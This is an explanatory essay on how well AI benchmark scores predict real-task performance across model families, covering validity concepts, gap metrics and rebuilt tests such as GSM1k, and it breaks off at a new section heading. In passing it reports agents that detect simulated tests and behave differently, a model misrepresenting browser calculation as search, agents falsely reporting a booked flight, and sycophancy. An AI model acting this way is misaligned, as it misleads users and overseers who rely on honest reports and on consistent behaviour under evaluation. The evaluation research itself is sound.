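# Measuring the gulf of generalisation between benchmarks and real tasks across AI model families

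## What a benchmark score is meant to say about real work

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions with an answer key, while others require the model to repair a faulty program. Developers publish the scores when they release a model. Companies use them to choose what to buy, regulators to decide which systems deserve a closer look, and safety researchers to judge whether models have gained a dangerous ability. Most of these readers want to know how a model will perform on real tasks, meaning work or requests that arise outside testing and are judged by whoever needs the result. How well do benchmark scores predict that performance, and do they predict it equally well for models from different developers?

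Benchmarks influenced AI research long before chatbots existed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how, in 1987, a speech-recognition benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a long slump in interest and funding. The present boom began in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark.

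*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the key. Only the task and the metric can be inspected directly, so the claim that they represent the phenomenon needs evidence.

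### How a model gets its score

To run a model on a benchmark, an evaluator puts each question in a prompt with instructions, chooses settings such as the temperature (how random the model's word choices are), collects the responses, extracts an answer from each and scores it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, warns in *Why benchmarking is hard* that choices made at every step can change the result. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch compared four popular software libraries and found that they used different prompts and temperatures. The same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the set-up, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

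Scores also vary by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Epoch AI therefore runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points, compared with a published score of 65%. Epoch attributes the difference to evaluation settings but could not trace it further, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

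On tasks with many steps, a score also depends on the software and computers used to run the model. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and runs it through the task, for example by passing its commands to a file editor and returning the results. The Decoder reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by up to 11 percentage points. When engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line environment, up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in their computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

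A benchmark score applies to a model in a particular arrangement, which includes the setting it runs under. A configuration is one model under one setting, such as a level of reasoning effort. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 548 configurations on a single public leaderboard in July 2026, many of them the same model at different levels of effort.

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage of data, architecture and training methods. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 models from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. One developer can have more than one family, as Meta does with Llama 3 and OPT. Models in the same family learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so they are likely to share strengths and weaknesses. Twenty models from one family therefore provide much less evidence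 about how benchmarks relate to real work than twenty independent models would.

### The three gulfs

The phrase "gulf of generalisation" comes from Shreya Shankar and Hamel Husain, who teach AI Evals for Engineers and PMs, a course on testing applications built on language models ("evals" are the tests, "PMs" product managers). The course material included drafts of their book *Evals for AI Engineers* (2026). They divide the difficulties of building such applications into three gulfs. Shankar and her co-authors also describe these gulfs in *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025), a paper on a tool for running language models over large collections of documents. They credit the idea to Donald Norman, who wrote about gulfs between people and the devices they try to use.

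The gulf of comprehension lies between the developer and the data, because there are too many documents and outputs for anyone to read them all. The gulf of specification lies between the developer and the model. Developers have to work out what they want and then express it in a prompt, and they usually manage neither at the first attempt. The gulf of generalisation lies between the model and the data. Even when the prompt is clear, according to the DocWrangler paper, models "may fail to generalize correctly to the user's actual data". The course's lesson page, Parlance Labs' *This Week's Overview*, describes this gulf as "unexpected failures on new inputs".

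*AI Evals* (Gupta and Husain, 2025) gives the example of an application that reads incoming email, extracts the sender's name and summarises what the sender wants. If the summaries are too long because the prompt didn't specify a length, that is a failure of specification. The model fails to generalise if it returns Elon Musk as the sender of an email that only mentions him, since the instruction was clear and the model misapplied it to an unusual email. *How to think about evals* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025) notes that rewriting the prompt helps with specification, while generalisation may require breaking the task into smaller pieces. Gupta and Husain expect some of the generalisation gulf to remain however good models become, since no model will be right on every input.

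All this concerns how one application handles new inputs, which its developer can check directly with the application and data to hand. Benchmarks raise the wider question of whether results on public tests carry over to real tasks in general, and whether they do so to the same degree for every model family. Husain and Shankar are sceptical of benchmarks for this purpose. Their online FAQ, also titled *AI Evals*, gives the example of an agent that cancels customers' orders. The agent needs to pick the right order and wait for the cancellation to go through before announcing it, and a high score on GPQA Diamond or Terminal-Bench gives little information about whether it will do either.

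Yet the same FAQ says that benchmark scores can help in choosing a promising model to start from. They can only help if they carry some information about which of several models will do better on the task at hand, and one can try to measure how much. It also matters whether performance drops by the same amount for every model family between benchmarks and real tasks. If every family did ten points worse on real tasks, a buyer who only wanted the best model could ignore the drop, but if one family lost two points and another twenty, a buyer who relied on the leaderboard could choose the wrong supplier.

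### Where a test departs from real use

One reason a model can do worse on real work than on a benchmark is that the inputs differ. The AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions often serve as a benchmark, forbids calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that its setters therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Engineers and accountants have to work with whatever numbers their tasks involve, even when the arithmetic is hard.

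A benchmark and a real task can have the same inputs but different standards of success. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a logic puzzle with elaborate rules about how to lay out the answer. A model that solves the puzzle but breaks a layout rule scores zero, even though its answer would satisfy someone who only wanted the solution. A grader can just as easily pass a model that has failed the task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. A grader who reads only that message will pass the agent even if the airline's database has no reservation for the traveller.

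Real use also tends to involve a person interacting with the model, whereas a benchmark question is usually complete from the start. In an example from the DocWrangler paper, somebody asks a model to extract the complaints from a set of student course reviews. They may find that the output doesn't match what they mean by a complaint, or that it groups problems they would rather keep separate, and they ask again. A fixed question doesn't test this process, or what happens when a user explains the problem badly or believes a wrong answer. Evaluators seldom study these interactions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers on AI evaluation in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred evaluation and 15% combined the two.

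Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Cleric, a company whose agents investigate faults in software systems, tested its agents on simulated systems. According to ZenML's *The Annotated Guide to the Maven Evals Course*, the agents inferred from details such as the timing of responses that they were in a simulation, and behaved differently than in production. This is a software vendor's summary without figures, so it illustrates the problem but does little to establish how common it is.

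These differences should be considered separately because fixing one does not fix the others. An evaluator can replace exam questions with requests from real users and still grade the answers by exact match, with no user present. If scores hold up, this suggests that the change in inputs matters little, but it doesn't test the effect of the other differences, such as the grading method or the absence of a user.

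### Construct, criterion and incremental validity

Psychologists had to ask what a test score shows long before AI researchers did, and the terms for discussing the question come from psychology. A construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly and that a test is intended to measure, such as intelligence or mathematical reasoning. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the term this meaning in the 1950s, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to AI.

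Suppose an accounts department wants a model to check suppliers' invoices, and has a dozen candidates with a GSM8K score for each.

Construct validity is the extent to which a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. A high GSM8K score, for example, is only partial evidence of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but solving them also takes reading comprehension and plain arithmetic, and there are signs that some models had seen the questions in training. A high score is weaker evidence for broader claims, such as claims about logical reasoning in general.

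Criterion validity is how well the score predicts some outside result, the criterion. Here the criterion might be the share of invoices that the head of accounts later finds were correctly checked. Gevers and Daelemans ask whether the differences a benchmark shows between models correspond to differences in the outcome one cares about. Examining the content of GSM8K would not answer this, so the department would have to try all twelve models on the same invoices and compare the results with the scores.

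Incremental validity is what a benchmark adds to a prediction beyond a measure of general ability. Zhu traces the idea to a 1963 paper by Lee Sechrest. Suppose the department does find that models with high GSM8K scores check invoices well. Large, recent models tend to be better at most things, including invoices and word problems, so the department might have chosen the same model using an average over a few unrelated benchmarks. If so, GSM8K has criterion validity but no incremental validity, because the department could have learned the same thing from the other benchmarks.

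A benchmark can also have one kind of validity without another. GSM8K might predict invoice checking very well because both reward careful reading, even if reasoning contributes little to either. The reason need not matter to the accounts department as long as the prediction holds. But it could fail for a family whose developer had trained its models on thousands of similar word problems, because those models could score well on GSM8K without reading carefully. A correlation found in five families may fail in the sixth, and it is most likely to fail when nobody knows why it held.

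AI researchers often skip these steps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly report benchmark results as if these were capabilities. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the validity conditions they know well are statistical: the questions should be a representative sample, the test-taker should not have seen them, and there should be enough of them. Psychologists would require much more before interpreting a score as an ability.

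### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how much evidence benchmark makers offer. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then went through those, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

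Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or chance. For example, a model that would answer 70% of all questions of some kind correctly will score between about 64% and 76% on 95% of random samples of 200 questions. Exact matching was the most common metric, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

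The number most relevant to real work is in the appendix, which shows that 23 articles, or about one in twenty, compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. For example, an article might compare a model's score on medical exam questions with its usefulness to practising doctors. The main text gives 31.2%, but that figure appears to include 119 benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves.

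These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and anything after 2024, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0. Later work gives little reason to think that newer benchmarks are much better supported. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, still finds that few, if any, have had this kind of validation. It also points out that this makes new tests harder to validate, because the usual method is to check that a new test agrees with an established test of the same ability, and in AI the established test may itself be invalid.

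## Ways to express the gap as a number

Checking a benchmark against real work requires each model's benchmark score and its success rate on real tasks. Researchers can compare the two in several ways, and these can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

Suppose developers A, B and C each released one model last year (A1, B1 and C1) and a better one this year (A2, B2 and C2). A buyer looks up all six models' scores on a benchmark, then tries the models on tasks from its own business and measures the share that each completes satisfactorily. All the numbers are fictional.

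| Model | Benchmark score (%) | Real-task success (%) | Level gap (points) | Benchmark rank | Real-task rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| A2 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| B1 | 55 | 31 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| B2 | 75 | 42 | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| C1 | 50 | 28 | 22 | 6 | 5 |
| C2 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 3 | 2 |

### Level gap

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

level gap = benchmark score − success rate on real tasks

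The gap averages 33.2 points across the six models, but 45 points for family A, 28.5 for B and 26 for C. A buyer who took 33 points off every benchmark score would expect A2 to complete 47% of the tasks, but it completes only 30%.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured a level gap on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs. It asked the software's maintainers whether they would accept repairs written by five models. The models' automatic test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

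Expressing the gap as a ratio can also change the conclusion. A1's success rate on real tasks is 33% of its benchmark score, and A2's is 38%. By this measure A2, the newer model in family A, comes closer to its benchmark score than A1 does, although the gap in points grew from 40 to 50.

Subtraction only makes sense if both numbers are on the same scale, and often they aren't. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, reports an Elo rating, as used in chess. To put benchmarks on the same scale, Zhu standardises each one by subtracting the average score and dividing by the spread of the scores. Standardised scores are fine for correlations and predictions, but they can't be used to measure a gap in average level because standardising sets the average of every measure to zero.

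### Rank agreement

For a buyer who only wants the best model, what counts is whether the benchmark puts the models in the right order. The usual measure of this is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the six models, the squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43. The benchmark leader, A2, comes fourth on real tasks. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which made the tests in SWE-bench Verified stricter, found a correlation of 0.79 between the old and new rankings of 30 software agents, and described even that as a sign of substantial instability.

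Within each family, the newer model does better on both measures. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the share of pairs of models that come in the same order on both measures, minus the share that come in opposite orders. Of the 15 pairs here, 10 are in the same order and 5 are reversed, which gives a tau of 0.33. Each reversed pair has one model from family A and one from B or C. The other four models are in the same order on both measures, so without family A both correlations would be 1.

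Rank agreement and the level gap can vary independently. If every model's score drops by the same amount, ρ stays at 1, however large the drop. The average gap could also be zero even though the models ranked very differently on the benchmark and on real tasks, if some did better on real tasks and others did worse.

Buyers care more about the top of a ranking than the bottom, but Spearman's correlation gives both equal weight. One alternative is the Jaccard score for the top three models on each measure, which is the number of models in both lists divided by the number in either. In the example, B2 and C2 are in both lists and A2 and B1 are in one each, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. When Gevers and Daelemans compared commonsense benchmarks with tasks that should need common sense, the average score was never above 0.25, or roughly one shared model in each pair of lists. On average, a model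 moved six places out of 23 between the two rankings.

### Difference in rate of improvement

Forecasters often care less about how good models are now than about how fast they are improving. The relevant measure for them is

difference in rate = (points gained on the benchmark − points gained on real tasks) / years

With more than two models, one can fit a straight line to benchmark scores by release date, fit another to real-task scores, and subtract the second slope from the first. A positive difference means the level gap is widening.

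In the example, each family gained 20 points on the benchmark in a year. On real tasks, A gained 10 points, B 11 and C 12, so the differences are 10, 9 and 8 points a year. Family A barely stands out on this measure, so a forecaster could reasonably treat the three families alike. A buyer could not, because A's level gap is at least 16 points larger than the others'.

Rates are also harder to estimate than levels, because a trend line depends heavily on which models are in the sample. METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, which meant dropping GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The level gap changed much less, from 24.2 to 20.6 points. The estimated trend therefore depended a good deal on GPT-5,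 the only one of the five models that didn't come from Anthropic.

### Prediction error for a new family

A level gap does no harm if it is predictable. If models are known to complete about half as many real tasks as their benchmark scores suggest, readers can halve the scores. To test such a rule, researchers can apply it to models whose results were not used to derive it.

Suppose the buyer has tried only the models from B and C. The best straight line through those four is

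real-task success = 0.57 × benchmark score − 0.4

It fits all four to within half a point, but it predicts success rates of 33.8% for A1 and 45.2% for A2, about 14 and 15 points above their true rates of 20% and 30%. The close fit to the four is therefore not good evidence that the benchmark predicts real work.

A common summary is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. A leave-one-family-out test measures the errors with each model family left out in turn. The RMSE is 14.5 points when family A is left out, smaller when B or C is left out, and 10.2 points over all six models.

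To judge whether 10.2 points is a lot, one can compare the predictions with a crude guess that gives every model the average success rate:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions only as good as the crude guess give 0. The example gives −0.89, so the buyer would have done better ignoring the benchmark and guessing 32% for everyone. Negative values also occur in practice. When Gevers and Daelemans predicted results for families left out of the fit, their best R² was 0.48 on a task about false beliefs, but every value for sarcasm was below zero.

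The same approach can measure incremental validity. Zhu makes one set of predictions from a single measure of general ability and another from a richer description of the model, then subtracts the second set's mean squared error from the first's. A positive difference means the extra information made the predictions more accurate.

### Multiplicative error for rare behaviours

Percentage points are of little use for behaviour that is rare but serious, such as a model lying about what it has done. If this happens in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and a test predicts 15, the level gap is 0.005 percentage points. That sounds negligible, although the prediction is half as high again as the truth. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use a ratio instead:

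multiplicative error = the larger of (predicted rate / true rate) and (true rate / predicted rate)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives the example of a true rate of 10 in 100,000. Predictions of 15 and 6.67 in 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5, so this measure gives overestimates and underestimates equal weight.

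The ratio is undefined if a test finds no cases, because it would require dividing by zero. Williams and colleagues therefore replace K cases in N conversations with the rate (K + ½)/(N + 1). With this estimate, when two tests both find no cases, the smaller one can appear more accurate. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a test that finds no cases in 100,000 conversations gives an estimate of about 0.5 in 100,000, an error of 20 times. A test that finds none in 10,000 gives an estimate of about 5 in 100,000, an error of 2 times. Multiplicative errors based on zero counts should be reported with the sample size.

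Predicted rates can correlate well with actual rates even when some are wrong by a large factor. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 comparisons of predicted and actual rates. But one of their predictions for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

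### What it means for the gap to differ between families

In the example the measures give different impressions mainly because family A loses more than the others between the benchmark and real work. Statisticians describe this kind of pattern by splitting each score into parts:

score = overall mean + model + task + setting + interactions + noise

The model term measures how far a model is above or below average, and the task term measures how easy a task is. The setting is either the benchmark or real work, and its term measures how much easier or harder that setting is for models in general. An interaction is an effect of a particular combination, such as one model doing worse on real work than you would expect from its general ability and the general difficulty of real work.

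Subtracting a model's score on real tasks from its benchmark score cancels the overall mean and the model term, which are in both scores. Over many tasks, the differences between individual tasks average out. This leaves the difference between the two settings, which is the same for every model, and the interaction between this model and the setting. Without interactions and noise, every model would have the same level gap. The claim that the gap differs across families is therefore a claim that family and setting interact.

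The twelve scores in the example average 48.4. A2's two scores average 55, so its model term is +6.6. Real-task scores average 16.6 points below the overall mean, so A2's expected real-task score is 48.4 + 6.6 − 16.6 = 38.4%. A2 completes only 30% of real tasks, which leaves an interaction of −8.4 points. Of this, −5.9 is common to family A and −2.5 is particular to A2.

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalisability theory in the 1960s and 1970s. It estimates how much of a test result would stay the same if the examiner, questions or occasion changed. These conditions are called facets. The analyst chooses an object of measurement, such as the students in an exam, and then estimates how much each facet and interaction adds to the variation in scores.

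*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers, with AI systems in place of students. The facets are the question, the judge and the run. The study uses three runs because an analyst with only one can't separate the joint interaction of system, question and judge from noise. The six-model example has only one score per model in each setting, so the −2.5 particular to A2 could also be noise.

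Generalisability theory also distinguishes relative from absolute reliability, and *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates both for language models. Relative reliability concerns differences between the things measured. If a harder exam lowers every student's mark by ten, relative reliability is unaffected, but the ten marks count as error in absolute reliability. Similarly, if every model scores lower on real tasks than on a benchmark by the same amount, the drop affects the level gap but not rank agreement.

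The analyst must also decide which conditions to average over. A condition, or facet, is random if its versions are interchangeable, and fixed if the result is about a particular version. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) treats the wording of the instructions as random but the number of solved examples in the prompt as fixed. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples, but Qwen won by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals on four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

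Benchmark and real work are fixed in this sense, because A2's average score across the two, 55%, is not useful. Families are better treated as random if the aim is to predict how a new developer's models will behave.

Interactions can be large even when the average effect of a setting is tiny. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But one scaffold, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, changed some scores substantially. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. The average change for the two models was an improvement of one point.

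Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined safety score would distinguish the models. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, too wide to support much of a conclusion. All the measurements came from benchmarks, and results from one Opus model and one Llama model can't show whether the rest of their families would behave similarly. The results do show that a setting can change individual models' scores by more than most leaderboard differences while leaving the average almost unchanged.

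*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) gives a ratio for how much such interactions matter. The ratio is the variation due to the interaction divided by the sum of that variation and the variation due to stable differences between models. A value near 1 means that a measurement mostly reflects the pairing of a model with a measuring instrument rather than the model itself. A comparable ratio for the six fictional models, with the benchmark and real tasks as the two instruments, is 0.53, so slightly more than half of the variation between models within one setting is due to the pairing (or to noise).

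### How noise lowers a correlation

A weak correlation between a benchmark and real work doesn't prove that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Either measure may simply be noisy. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation between models that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement. Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how it affects a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the benchmark × reliability of the real-task measure)

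Random noise in benchmark or real-task results lowers the observed correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the benchmark's reliability is 0.9, but a buyer tried each model on so few tasks that the reliability of the real-task results is 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.54. Repeating a measurement K times and averaging raises its reliability from R to KR/(1 + (K − 1)R). Four rounds of real tasks would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and the observed correlation to 0.68. Random noise doesn't systematically change the mean level gap, because errors in both directions tend to cancel out.

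Reversing the formula, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, can produce impossible values. Li and Ni took two measures of how hard images are for a model to learn and corrected the correlation between them within each of 100 classes of image. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was larger than 1 in absolute value, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by them gave enormous results. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals.

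The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same biased grader marks both the benchmark and the real tasks, the models it favours will score well on both, and the observed correlation can be too high. Spearman derived the formula for Pearson correlations, so it is only an approximation for rank correlations.

### How comparing only the best models lowers it further

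Most buyers choose between a few leading models with similar scores. Small errors can easily reorder models that are close together, so a benchmark that separates good models from bad ones may be of little help in choosing between good ones. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation r falls to

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

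where u is the spread of benchmark scores in the selected group divided by the spread among all models. A correlation of 0.8 over all models drops to 0.55 in a group with half the spread. In the six-model example, Spearman's correlation falls from 0.43 to −0.5 if the buyer considers only the benchmark's top three, though three models are far too few for a stable figure.

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks and found the same effect. Two benchmarks agreed less about models with neighbouring ranks than about models chosen at random, and the difference was larger for smaller groups of models. The benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models. The models are now old, but the statistical effect doesn't depend on their age. The paper suggests reporting agreement for groups of several sizes, such as 5, 10 and 20 models of adjacent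 rank.

The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size.

The range of the real-world outcome can also be too narrow. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied programmers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because of a US export order. Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro than Opus 4.8, the model most of them switched to. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of their code changes merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. But these programmers were already getting 92.7% of their changes merged before Fable 5 came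 out, so no model could have added more than 7.3 points. In a sample of changes from the study, the programmers who wrote the code did 95% of the merging themselves. The result is compatible both with Fable 5 being no more useful than Opus 4.8 and with it being considerably more useful in ways that a merge rate doesn't measure.

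## Experiments that rebuild a benchmark and retest the models

A model can score well on a benchmark and then do worse on new questions of the same kind. Its developer may have tuned it to the benchmark's own questions, a form of overfitting, or may have trained it more on that kind of question than rival models were. Researchers can test for both without using real tasks. They write new questions by the same method as the originals and retest the models, or they give every model the same training on that kind of question before testing it.

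### Image classifiers

By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet test pictures, and some of the apparent progress could have been specific to those pictures. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test of 10,000 new pictures, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, and paid workers to pick out the ones that showed a given object.

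Every model did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, though, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope is evidence against overfitting. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning, so overfitting should have lowered their scores more and pushed the slope below 1. Instead, the better models' scores fell slightly less. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that tuning had inflated every score by the same amount, but they think scores fell because the new pictures were harder.

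A small change in how the pictures were selected was enough to make the test harder. For each picture, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object. They matched this share to the original test's for the results above. It averaged 73%, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they used only the pictures with the most agreement, the share averaged 93% and accuracy rose 2.1 points above the original. All the labels were correct in both sets. This one choice about data cleaning moved the average score by 14 points, so a drop on a rebuilt test doesn't show overfitting unless the two tests are equally hard.

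Recht and colleagues also sketch a simple model that would produce a drop without a change of order. Each classifier has a single level of skill, s, and the difficulty of the pictures in a test follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A harder test has a larger μ and lowers everyone's accuracy, but the classifier with more skill still comes first. For the order to change, some classifiers must be better at the old questions than their skill on the new ones would suggest. In the terms used earlier, model and test must interact.

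Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to see how widely the straight line holds. They compared accuracy on pictures like those in the training set with accuracy on pictures that differed in some way, such as satellite images from later years. On a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%, the line fitted almost perfectly in most cases. R² was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for the satellite images. (Here R² measures how well the line fits these models, not how well it would predict a new family.)

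There were exceptions. On slides of breast tissue, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at a new one. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife photographs.

The wildlife result is a reason for caution when comparing language models. Within each of these comparisons, all the models learned the task from the same training pictures, and the two lines appeared when some models had first been trained on other data. Language model developers each use their own training data, much of it secret, so each model family could have its own line.

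### A fresh copy of GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) rebuilt GSM8K, as Recht and colleagues had rebuilt ImageNet. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write new school mathematics problems without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and aimed for the same number of solution steps. The new benchmark, GSM1k, contains the 1,205 problems that remained after checks for correctness and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

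Zhang and colleagues took more care than most to show that GSM1k and GSM8K were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

The table averages the published results by family. A positive number means the models did worse on GSM1k. The standard prompt includes five solved problems from GSM8K's training set, while the alternative uses eight from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format.

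| Family | Models | Average drop, standard prompt (points) | Average drop, alternative prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Phi | 6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral | 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma | 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini | 4 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The model families differ, but the size of the difference depends on the prompt. Llama 3 appears overfitted with the standard prompt but shows almost no sign of overfitting with the alternative. Scores for Yi and Phi drop clearly with both prompts.

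Differences in model capability also explain part of the pattern. With the standard prompt, the two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models lost 5.4 and 6.2 points, while the two 70-billion-parameter ones lost 1.1 and 1.4. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test, which they think is more likely than Mistral having kept GSM8K out of the training data for its largest model alone. Most models in the GPT, Gemini and Claude rows are strong, so those families look better than they would in a comparison of equally capable models.

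A fairer comparison is between five models with similar GSM8K scores, from 78.5% to 79.2% with the standard prompt. On the new test, Phi-3-mini (the version with the shorter context window) lost 4.0 points, Mistral Medium lost 3.5, Mistral Small lost 2.2, Claude 3 Haiku lost 0.9 and Gemini Pro gained 0.1. Each change has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so no single one is strong evidence, but together they are consistent with the family averages.

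Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models whose scores dropped had memorised GSM8K. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, assuming that a model assigns higher probability to text it has seen. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop, which suggests that memorisation is part of the explanation. It is clearly not the whole explanation, because Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their drops were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. A Mistral model that another team had specialised for mathematics dropped 7.2 points despite assigning the test a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on reasoning that resembled GSM8K solutions without using the questions themselves. Developers can also overfit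 by choosing the version of a model with the best benchmark score.

Even the models with large drops could do the work. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved half of the new problems.

### Problems published after the models

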